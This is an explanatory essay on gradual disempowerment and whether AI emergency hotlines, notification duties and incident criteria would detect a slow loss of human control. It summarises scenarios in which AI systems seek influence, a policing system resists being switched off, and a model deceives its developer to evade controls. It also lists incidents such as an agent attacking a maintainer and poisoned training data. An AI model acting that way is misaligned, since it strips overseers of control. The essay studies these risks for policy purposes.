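# International AI emergency bodies and the gradual loss of human control without a crisis

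## Gradual disempowerment and the bodies built for AI emergencies

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over work and judgement that people used to supply. Firms, ministries and households each hand over tasks for ordinary reasons, mostly because AI is cheaper or better. Together, these decisions leave people with less say over how their societies run, even though no AI seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), contrasting it with the abrupt takeover that AI safety researchers discuss more often.

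Meanwhile, governments have started to prepare for AI emergencies. An emergency body is any international arrangement triggered by an event, such as a hotline between capitals, a duty to notify other countries, or a response team or plan. A recent example is the US–China channel for AI incidents. One analyst in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to be triggered by an incident such as an AI agent breaking into a website.

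An emergency hotline is useful only when someone has an incident to report. In a given year, human loan officers might read 7% of loan applications, down from 9% the year before, and a finance ministry's economists might stop checking a model's forecasts because the forecasts are better than their own. Officials would have no reason to call the hotline about either change, since nothing has malfunctioned and borrowers may well be getting faster answers. If the loss of control consists of ten thousand changes like these, the hotline can work perfectly for thirty years without anyone using it to report that loss.

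How much this matters depends on whether such a process is plausible in the first place.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. These systems are far from perfect, but they work well enough that shops stock food people want to eat and most governments want their citizens alive and working.

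People control institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. Institutions also depend on people, which limits what they can do. A firm needs staff, so it has to offer terms they will accept. An army needs soldiers who will obey, which limits the orders a general can give. A movement that ruins its followers tends to lose them. Nobody designed these limits or has to enforce them, because an institution stops working when people withdraw. Kulveit and colleagues call votes and purchases explicit mechanisms and the effect of dependence implicit alignment, where "alignment" means that what a system produces roughly matches what people want. Dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

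AI weakens both supports. It reduces dependence on people directly, because once software can do the work of clerks, analysts and eventually soldiers, their threat to resign loses its force. It weakens the explicit mechanisms indirectly. Consumers steer an economy only in proportion to what they have to spend, and most people's money comes from wages. Votes are less vulnerable because nobody has to earn one, but they work through officials who understand the choices in front of them and can carry out a different one. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority, but actual power has moved to automated processes that run regardless of whether they participate. Elections would still take place on schedule, and observers might find nothing wrong with them. The paper's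 explanation is that an organisation that treats human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will rationally get rid of it.

Existing institutions already reward some outcomes that people do not want. An app maker, for instance, earns more when users cannot put their phones down. Human employees pursue such rewards with limited skill, and their scruples sometimes hold them back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems may pursue these rewards harder, so a society could drift further from what its members want even if none of its incentives changed.

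People would go along with this mostly because those who hold back lose out to competitors. If one of two rival insurers keeps a human assessor on every claim, it spends more to process each claim, settles more slowly and loses customers. Its managers may follow the trend despite disliking it, or they may refuse and go out of business. Either way, the remaining insurers no longer have a human assess every claim. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states, which would have slower growth and weaker militaries if they held back. The argument does not assume that an AI has hostile goals or that anyone intends harm.

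The pressure could also work through people who keep their jobs and use AI in them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, examines "situational" disempowerment, in which a person's use of AI leads to a distorted picture of reality or to value judgements that are not authentically their own. It treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural, but it also describes how situational disempowerment could contribute to that scenario. If teams of people and AI produced work whose values differed systematically from those of people working alone, and were also more efficient, they would win the contracts, and the values reflected in economically important work would shift towards theirs.

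When one institution drifts, a society can normally use others to correct it. Parliaments regulate markets, for example, and newspapers publicly criticize parliaments. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough with AI, because drift in each domain worsens drift in the rest. Firms that take in most of an economy's income can lobby for rules that increase it further. Culture shapes what voters regard as normal, including how much they mind a machine making decisions. AI is also changing the economy, politics and culture at the same time, so none of them may be left in a state to correct the others. In the paper's strongest claim, the process ends with people irreversibly unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even enough to keep themselves alive. The version for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, reflects that claim in its title, *Position: Humanity Faces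 Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

This argument is a chain of conditionals, some stronger than others. It is hard to dispute that competition rewards automation, but much less clear that institutions neglect people whose labour they do not need. Rich countries spend enormous sums on pensioners, most of whom do not work. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners vote, that they paid in, and that working people expect to become pensioners, so the old draw their security from an economy that still runs on labour. That reply seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that votes and moral expectations also help protect pensioners, and nobody knows how much protection they would provide if the economy did not run on labour.

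Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the people in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario do not fight back. He points out that the feedback loops all push towards more disempowerment, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and provoke counter-movements, and he expects countries to diverge. The history of technology mostly supports him on this point. But his objection concerns how smooth the slide would be, and it does not change the incentives. An opposition movement would still have to beat firms and states that gain from automating. If he is right about the conflict, the process will also produce events that emergency bodies may be able to respond to.

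### Who pays for the state

The mechanism is easiest to see in taxation. A government that depends on taxing wages has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed, and that reason is weaker if it depends on taxing the profits of AI companies instead.

At present the dependence is strong. Corporate income tax supplied 11.9% of tax revenue in 2023 on average across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Personal and corporate income tax together supplied 36.4%. Subtraction puts personal income tax at about 24.5%, twice the corporate figure, and social security contributions, which fall mainly on wages, come on top. (Personal income tax also covers dividends and rent, so not all of it is a tax on work.)

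These figures also show no sign that the shift has begun. The OECD (2025) credited labour taxes with driving revenues to a record high in 2024. Revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of 36 countries as governments raised effective tax rates on labour, and social security contributions grew as a share of GDP in 26. By this measure, rich states were relying more on taxing workers than before. Any evidence that disempowerment is already under way would have to come from something other than tax data.

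The economists Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that if AI replaces labour across a broad range of tasks, the traditional tax bases may erode just when redistribution is most needed. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they conclude that the main tax burden will have to move away from labour, and that taxing the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate may become desirable in the longer term.

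This is sensible public finance, since the money has to come from somewhere, but it looks like the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government that gets its revenue from a handful of AI companies can pay for hospitals without needing anyone to be well enough to work, but it does need to keep those companies content.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process, and urges legislatures to pass it before governments lose their incentive to do so. The argument for acting early is good, but early legislation would secure the money without restoring governments' dependence on their citizens. Citizens would live partly on a transfer that a later government could cut, and they would have little besides the vote to protect it.

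The token-tax proposal and Kulveit and colleagues both use the usual precedent, the rentier state, which lives off oil or mineral income instead of its people's labour. The record of such states is more mixed than the theory suggests. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous public services but very little say in government. Norway earns a large income from petroleum and remains a democracy, though it also taxes its workers heavily and had democratic institutions before it found oil. So the need for tax revenue is only one of several reasons a government listens to its citizens. Even an oil state still needs human police, teachers and civil servants, whereas a heavily automated state might not.

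### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" to mean that people stay well off but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms.

Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be. Let Y be the size of the economy and s the share of its income that people receive and spend, so that human income is s × Y. Start with Y at 100 and s at 0.6, which gives people 60. Over some decades the economy grows tenfold while the human share drops to 0.12. People now receive 0.12 × 1,000, or 120, twice what they had before. Household surveys would report good times. Yet human spending now steers 12% of the economy where it used to steer 60%, and the rest goes on data centres, power plants and whatever else the automated part of the economy orders. (On paper, human shareholders may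 own all of it. What counts for influence is who decides.)

In this toy model, the relative loss is the fall in s. An absolute loss occurs if s later shrinks faster than Y grows for long enough that s × Y no longer covers what people need. It can also happen through higher prices, if automated firms outbid households for land and energy.

The relative form can therefore look like prosperity, and for a while people do prosper. GDP, household income and life expectancy measure absolute levels, so all of them can rise while the human share falls. The same applies to government and culture. A state may deliver quick and courteous services through decisions that no citizen can follow or change. People may enjoy more music and better journalism than ever, with AI systems producing most of it.

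According to Kulveit and colleagues, the problem with gradual disempowerment is that it may undermine the usual means of correcting course. People who notice that something is going badly strike, sue, boycott or vote, and these remedies weaken as the human share shrinks. Landed aristocrats also lost much of their relative power during the industrial revolution, and many stayed rich and few people today mourn the change, but they lost it to other humans, who had an interest in keeping society fit for humans to live in.

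Absolute disempowerment would presumably produce events that a government could recognise, such as hunger, evictions and people losing their liberty without recourse. An emergency body alerted only by these events would learn of the problem after the means of responding had withered.

### Hotlines, notification duties and response plans

A hotline is a standing line of communication between governments for use in a crisis. The best-known one links Washington and Moscow, which set it up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

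A notification duty requires a government to tell others promptly when a certain kind of event happens. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders.

A response plan sets out who will do what once an event occurs, sometimes with a team ready to do it. When an earthquake overwhelms a country, for example, foreign search-and-rescue teams fly in under arrangements that the United Nations helps coordinate.

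Each of these waits for a trigger, a condition that starts an emergency body's response, such as a missile alert, a leak or a tremor. Waiting is appropriate for such a body, just as a fire brigade should go out only when a fire is reported.

A gradual loss of control may never trigger an emergency response. Emergency bodies might still help indirectly, if officials who prepare together for accidents build up contacts and information that are also useful for slower problems. But a government with a hotline and a response plan may feel falsely reassured about AI risk and pay less attention to what neither covers, which could leave it worse off than if it had built nothing. It is unclear whether governments can redesign these bodies to track human influence with measures like those Kulveit and colleagues propose, review the results on fixed dates, and declare a problem even in a year without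 a specific incident.

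## Whether control can be lost without a crisis moment

A crisis moment is a datable event that the public and governments recognise as an emergency calling for action. Someone who says that people could lose control of their societies without one might mean any of four things:

- No event: nothing notable ever happens, and influence drains away through ordinary decisions.
- Misread events: notable things happen, but people take them for something else, such as a labour dispute or a cyber incident.
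- Late crisis: an unmistakable crisis comes, but only after recovery has become impossible.
- Final trigger: years of slow erosion leave a society so fragile that a single shock brings it down.

An emergency body would fare differently in each case. If there is no event, it stays idle. If events are misread, it may work on the wrong problem. Its engineers might trace a breach, restore the server and close the file, while a strike over automation goes to a labour ministry instead. In a late crisis, nobody can do much, even though everyone agrees that there is an emergency. Only a final trigger gives the body the kind of job its founders had in mind, since containing the shock could give a weakened society more time.

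Some of the confusion comes from the word "event". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models six risks, including gradual loss of control, as a hazard, an event and a consequence. It adopts a definition of an event as an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances". Thirty years of automation would count as an event under that definition, even though a duty officer would have no single incident to log.

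### Christiano, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a quiet loss of control six years before Kulveit and colleagues did. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he observes that machine learning is better at pursuing goals people can measure quickly than the goals they actually have. A police force that relies on it may reduce the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints rather than preventing crime. As more of society runs this way, there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. He expects many people to vaguely sense a problem. Some states may slow down and fall behind their rivals. He also expects educated people to disagree in good faith about whether the situation is bad, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

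This claim is about whether people would recognize a crisis, and the second half of the post still describes plenty of dramatic events. Some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake, and occasionally one fails visibly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a policing system defends itself when officials try to switch it off. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects that failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, and he thinks its immediate effects might be hard to tell from any other breakdown of a complex system. In that case, the crisis would come late and people would misread it. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders find that an order is ignored and then that their emergency response runs into the same problem.

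He discussed the point of no return again in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. In his example, people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". They have no other workforce to fall back on, and the system they have built could stop them if they tried to undo it.

According to the 2019 post, societies may not respond until they get a clear warning shot, because precautions are expensive, but if they handle small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized failure to serve as that warning. An emergency body that responds competently to incidents could therefore prevent some of the events that would have alerted everyone else.

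A final trigger is central to the gradual path to catastrophe described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). Under its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-driven disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In its illustration of the accumulative path, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators and mirrors. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

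A grid attack is close to an ideal case for a hotline, at least in the first hour, because it happens at a specific time and place and operators would report it at once. But in Kasirzadeh's scenario, governments are by then too busy with crises at home to coordinate. Even if they contained the attack, society would still be fragile when the next one came. She associates emergency response with decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole system. She would use both approaches together, and her scenario supports this because its accumulative risk ends in an attack that calls for an emergency response.

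The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither a trigger nor any single transformative advance in AI. It also ends differently, since society may go on prospering, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account it weakens until it breaks. Evidence for one account therefore does not automatically support the other.

### The case for no event at all

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control without any notable event. The stronger claim, that the loss will happen without one, depends on four premises, each of which has problems.

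For control to be lost without a crisis, each step has to benefit the people it affects, or they would object. A firm that automates a task usually benefits by saving money, but the workers who used to do the task may not. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, their demands included rules on the use of AI. The benefits may also run out. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A collapse in wages would be a major economic event, unless governments had already replaced most people's pay with some other income.

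Losses would also have to be spread so thinly that no group has much reason to organise. Some losses are like this. When the law becomes too complex for citizens to follow, or when AI systems write most of what people read, everyone loses a little and there is no obvious victim. Job losses are more concentrated, because they tend to hit one occupation or one town at a time. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, and Jedlička points out that they may be better placed to organise than the workers whom earlier machines replaced. People also seldom strike over lost influence alone, so the premise fits losses of influence better than losses of income.

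For a gradual loss of control to go unnoticed, people would also have to compare each year only with the one before and forget how much say they used to have. Fisheries scientists know this pattern from their own field, where each generation takes the fish stocks it first saw as normal and so misses a decline that spans several careers. Someone who has never had a human read her loan application will not miss that either. But this kind of forgetting probably takes decades, and AI may move faster. In the comments under his post, Christiano wrote that the slow phase could look "pretty brief" to an onlooker, and he guessed that an open takeover might follow within something like a year of things going badly wrong. If the change were that quick, most adults would remember how things used to be. A slower change would let them forget, but it would also give opponents more time to organise.

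Bad information could have the same effect as forgetting. In Christiano's police example, residents might remember that their streets used to be safer but have only doctored statistics to check that memory against. This makes the premise more credible in a fast transition, though only for things people cannot see for themselves.

Finally, the means of correction have to weaken at least as fast as discontent grows. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with AI surveillance and automated forces could predict unrest and stop it before it puts real pressure on the government. This is plausible at a late stage, but early on the police are still human and voters can still remove a government, so discontent could produce major events for some years. Even at the late stage, their prediction fits a crisis better than a gradual loss of control without one, because some people would presumably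 protest before learning that protest no longer worked.

### The mechanisms Jedlička finds missing

In a critique published in August 2026, Jedlička criticizes the same weakness from a social science perspective. He accuses Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. His objection to one-way feedback loops applies to both accounts, and he names several social mechanisms that could redirect the process.

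People act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it. Similarly, Jedlička notes that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whether the public thinks it did. This complicates the claim about misread events, because people can misread in both directions. They may mistake a symptom of disempowerment for an ordinary labour dispute, or blame AI for a manager's bad decisions and start a backlash that slows automation.

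Beliefs can also turn into organised action. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička imagines two opposed blocs forming over AI: "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. People who form emotional bonds with AI may defend it. Jedlička cites a controlled study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Other people may feel that AI is taking away a freedom they value and push back, a response psychologists call reactance.

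Jedlička's remaining mechanisms are institutional. Early choices can be hard to undo, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Choices about how to train AI systems may likewise affect their successors. Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union, with its stronger tradition of worker protection, may absorb job losses more easily than the United States, and China's ruling party can control both deployment and public debate more tightly than either. He therefore expects AI to spread at several speeds and along several paths.

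He combines these in the idea of a "social singularity", a sudden break in social dynamics that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, possibly before anyone has built it. If he is right, the crisis could come early, while people can still change course, which none of the four claims allows for.

One of the defenders' answers is that the charge that the scenarios contain no opposition is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it, and her sketch of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss human-oversight rules, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against excessive autonomy. They expect these measures to be stopgaps, because the more economic value a restriction sacrifices, the more people gain by getting around it. In both accounts, opposition exists but mostly fails.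 The Luddites also failed, and Jedlička grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

Some of his mechanisms support the opposing view. Early choices that nobody can undo make a late crisis more likely, and people who are attached to their AI companions will vote to keep them. Divergence between countries supports his case better. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that countries that hold back on automation may end up poorer and weaker. But as long as some hold back, citizens of a heavily automated state can see in those countries what they have lost, which would make their comparison points less likely to shift.

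Jedlička also concedes that, although past societies mostly found a new balance after technological upheaval, nothing guarantees the same luck with AI systems that think better than people do, and he warns against survivorship bias. He adds that a failed revolt may entrench the existing order for decades, and he can imagine events following the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out without apparent warning. He treats his historical cases as aids to thought and does not work out when each mechanism would prevail. His critique therefore seriously weakens the claim that nothing notable would happen, but it does much less to weaken the claim that people could lose control.

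### Would people notice?

A simpler objection, which doesn't rely on sociology, is that people are not stupid, and if they were losing control of their own societies, they would notice and stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice and stop a gradual loss of control, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to sway both policy and public opinion. This is a reasonable explanation of why people might fail to stop the process, but it explains little about whether they would notice it. Governments can notice a problem without stopping it. They have known for decades about greenhouse gases, which Kasirzadeh offers as a parallel, and emissions kept growing for most of that time.

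Christiano takes a middle position, in which people notice that something is wrong but disagree about what it is, so they push for the wrong reforms. For example, an angry public might force the breakup of an AI company but leave every ministry as dependent on its software as before.

The objection is stronger if people have AI to help them. In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the intermediate scenarios are unstable. He expected people who still had fairly well-behaved AI to use it to build better-behaved AI, and together they would undo most of the damage, including the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If they could no longer undo it, the loss of control would continue until it was nearly total. This is a good reason to doubt that a comfortable, partial loss of control would last long. But it holds only if whoever controls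 the AI wants the damage undone, and companies that earn money from clicks have so far been slow to stop maximising them.

Watching also cannot reveal whether people still have a power, since they often do not know themselves until they try to use it. Christiano's generals find out only by giving an order. A parliament that has not overruled its automated tax authority in fifteen years may believe that it still could, and so may everyone who observes it.

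### How well each claim holds up

The claim that events would be misread is the best supported, because it requires little to be true. Workers already strike over AI and criminals already use it to break into computers, and officials treat each case as an ordinary labour dispute or crime. They are usually right to, since the writers' strike, for example, was a labour dispute. The mistake would be never considering the cases together. Nobody has shown that today's cases together amount to a gradual loss of control, so the claim is well supported only if we assume that such a loss is under way.

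Heavy delegation, irreversible choices and the difficulty of knowing which powers still work make a late crisis plausible, but the idea is untested. No one can say where the point of no return lies, and people might pass it without any visible sign.

The final trigger is possible. Power grids and financial markets fail in cascades, and Kasirzadeh draws on research into both. Her account of an AI cascade is still a thought experiment, which she proposes to test with simulations.

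The claim that no notable event ever occurs is the weakest of the four. All its premises would have to hold in every country for as long as the process lasts, and the strikes and protests of the past few years already count against it. It is easier to believe that particular losses, such as people's influence over culture or their ability to follow the law, could happen from start to finish without a notable event, because they are thinly spread and hard to measure.

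## What sets off an emergency mechanism, and what does not

A duty officer decides whether to warn another country by checking the event against a written condition, not by judging how notable it is. These conditions differ more than the word "emergency" suggests, and some apply before anyone is harmed.

### Four legal triggers

The early-notification convention that followed Chernobyl applies to accidents that release radioactive material or are likely to. The material must have crossed a border, or be something that may cross one, in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The government responsible must promptly tell the countries at risk when the accident happened, what kind it was and, where appropriate, its exact location. This duty can begin before anyone falls ill, but only if there has been an accident. If a plant discharges small, permitted amounts of radioactive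 water for forty years, the treaty never requires its government to notify other countries, whatever the total.

Under the International Health Regulations, countries warn the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks. Annex 2 of the regulations names four diseases that a country must always notify, even if it has only one case: smallpox, polio from a wild virus, influenza from a subtype new to humans, and SARS. For other outbreaks, officials work through four questions:

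- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the country has 24 hours to notify WHO. One question is whether the event is unusual, so sudden problems are more likely to lead to a notice than familiar ones. Seasonal influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people in a typical year, but governments do not send WHO an emergency notice each winter. A single patient with a new strain is enough for one. This is sensible for influenza because WHO tracks the seasonal kind by other means.

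The European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to report "serious incidents", in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Its best-known threshold is a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, counts only if it results in harm such as death or injury. One clause covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no one is injured.

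In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) find that this deception clause is the only trigger in either AI law that clearly works without confirmed harm. They call the European clause on fundamental rights a partial exception.

The fundamental-rights clause comes closest to covering gradual disempowerment. If the law gives people a right to have a human decide their case, a ministry that automates those decisions breaks the law even if no one is injured. But a parliament can repeal that right, perhaps because citizens prefer the faster service, and automating the decisions would then no longer be a breach.

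A trigger could be broader still. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that before releasing an advanced system, developers write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. It would then have to report evidence that an amateur had done so with the model's help, even if the amateur had attacked nobody.

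Ortega restricts his scheme to extreme threats that could kill thousands of people within months, so it would not cover a slow loss of human influence. But it could be adapted. For example, a ministry might have to state, before automating its benefit decisions, that its staff could take the work back within six months. The retirement of the last staff who knew how to do the work would then be a reportable event with a specific date. However, the claim has to be written down beforehand, and a ministry has little reason to volunteer a claim that it expects to become false.

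### The US–China incident channel

The newest arrangement, which President Trump and President Xi agreed on in Washington in September 2026, has no published trigger. It followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into real websites. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House fact sheet describes "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council uses "AI incidents" instead. Both announcements also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November.

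The published terms go no further than that. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, discussed it again in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would use it to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that he gave no start date and did not explain how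 the two sides would handle alerts.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the public accounts of that meeting do not supply the missing details. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety risks and wants AI to remain under human control at all times. It does not mention the incident channel. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured safeguards on at least a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

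The main AI result that Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an agreement between the two leaders that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worries that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people. That would be gradual disempowerment on a small scale. A general who approved every one of 400 recommendations would still be "involved" in each, so neither government would have anything to report.

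The two governments have not publicly settled what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, who decides that, how quickly the other side must be told and what the message must contain. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expected the work to require dedicated technical staff.

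The analysts VOA interviewed nevertheless have similar incidents in mind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems. If they are right, the channel will be used to report specific events. The phrases about human control and human judgement are more relevant to gradual disempowerment, but Bessent applied his phrase to the dialogue, which holds scheduled meetings and does not need an incident to trigger them.

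### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether criteria like these catch the incidents they exist to catch. Most of the group work at the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a non-profit organisation. They drew up 27 candidate considerations from AI law, incident databases and other fields such as public health, nuclear safety and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

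1. **AI causation:** whether AI was a causal factor, and with what confidence.
2. **Scope:** whether existing law excludes the incident, as it often does for military uses.
3. **Immediate escalation:** whether it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, or a developer's loss of control over its system. Any of these is enough, with or without confirmed harm.
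4. **Pattern:** whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period. If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster.
5. **Harm:** whether harm has occurred in a recognised category, and whether it reaches Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic").
6. **Cross-border spread:** whether containing it takes international coordination.
7. **Irreversible cross-border harm:** whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
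8. **Near miss:** whether a narrowly avoided incident has exposed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

The assessor reaches one of three verdicts: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues applied this sequence to ten cases, nearly all of them real and documented, and then varied the details to see when a verdict would change.

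| Case | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Deepfakes | Thousands of users made sexualised images of people without their consent with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers needed under three minutes to get 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
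| Psychological harm | Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Hostile coding agent | An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped a plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| Military targeting | Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
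| Missed warning | OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaign | Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | A network of over 280 websites planted Russian propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

Under the framework, five cases escalated, two produced alerts and three dropped out. It worked best for incidents that started suddenly, were severe on their own and had a clear link to AI. The cyber-espionage case, for instance, escalated immediately. In the school-shooting case, AI might have helped someone detect the danger but had not caused it.

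The test is modest. Gomez and colleagues both wrote and applied the criteria, ten cases cannot represent every kind of risk, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different verdicts. It is better evidence of how such criteria work when applied carefully than of what a regulator with forty reports to review would do. More usefully, they identify four design faults, each present in the AI Act, SB 53 or both.

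One fault in a trigger is requiring confirmed harm when the danger calls for earlier action. A developer may see its model give someone help with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. Gradual disempowerment fits the last condition well, but people dispute whether severe harm is likely. The time to intervene could be decades, which makes it hard to argue for raising the alarm in any particular month.

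Judging incidents one at a time can also keep an emergency mechanism from being set off. Grok's users made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, and any one image might score only 2 or 3 on the five-level scale. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding incidents up. But DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause.

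Some legal thresholds are impossible to apply in practice. Before a company could report a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, someone would have to list all the obligations, decide what counts as breaching each one and work out how that would show up in the company's data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are clear, but so high that a breach could cause documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still fall far below them. DORA falls between the two, with measurable thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

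The remaining fault, which matters most here, is that all these rules, including the eight criteria, assume discrete events. Some harms are ongoing or spread over many people, with no clear start, end or single incident.

### Always on or never on

Gomez and colleagues' main example of a standing condition is psychological harm from chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These people live in many countries, and their number stays about the same from week to week.

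If a notification duty covered this harm, the harm would meet the criteria on cross-border spread every day, so governments would have to notify each other every day. After a month the notices would contain nothing new, and officials would stop reading them, possibly missing the rare one that mattered. If the duty did not cover the harm because no event had taken place, half a million people a week would fall outside the system. A trigger that depends on whether a standing harm exists is therefore either always on or never on. Gomez and colleagues would instead base the trigger on abnormal changes in the harm, an approach they call tolerance-based monitoring.

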